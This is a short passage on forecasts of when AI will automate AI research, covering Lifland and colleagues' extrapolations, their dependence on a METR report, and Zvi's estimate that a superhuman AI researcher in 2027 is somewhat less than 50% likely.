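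Lifland and colleagues checked the forecast with several extrapolations. If AI's judgement about which experiments to run keeps improving at its recent pace, it reaches the required level by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that employees report gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup now, gives a median of February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for the forecast than it seems. Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why their earlier model had been so wrong.

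The forecasters relied most on the METR report, so its uncertainty carries over to their forecast. If the acceleration is 1.4-fold, the estimate that includes other companies' models, and AI still accounts for 80% of it, the speedup from AI would be only about 1.3-fold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. He finds the acceleration convincing once Anthropic's internal models are included, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.
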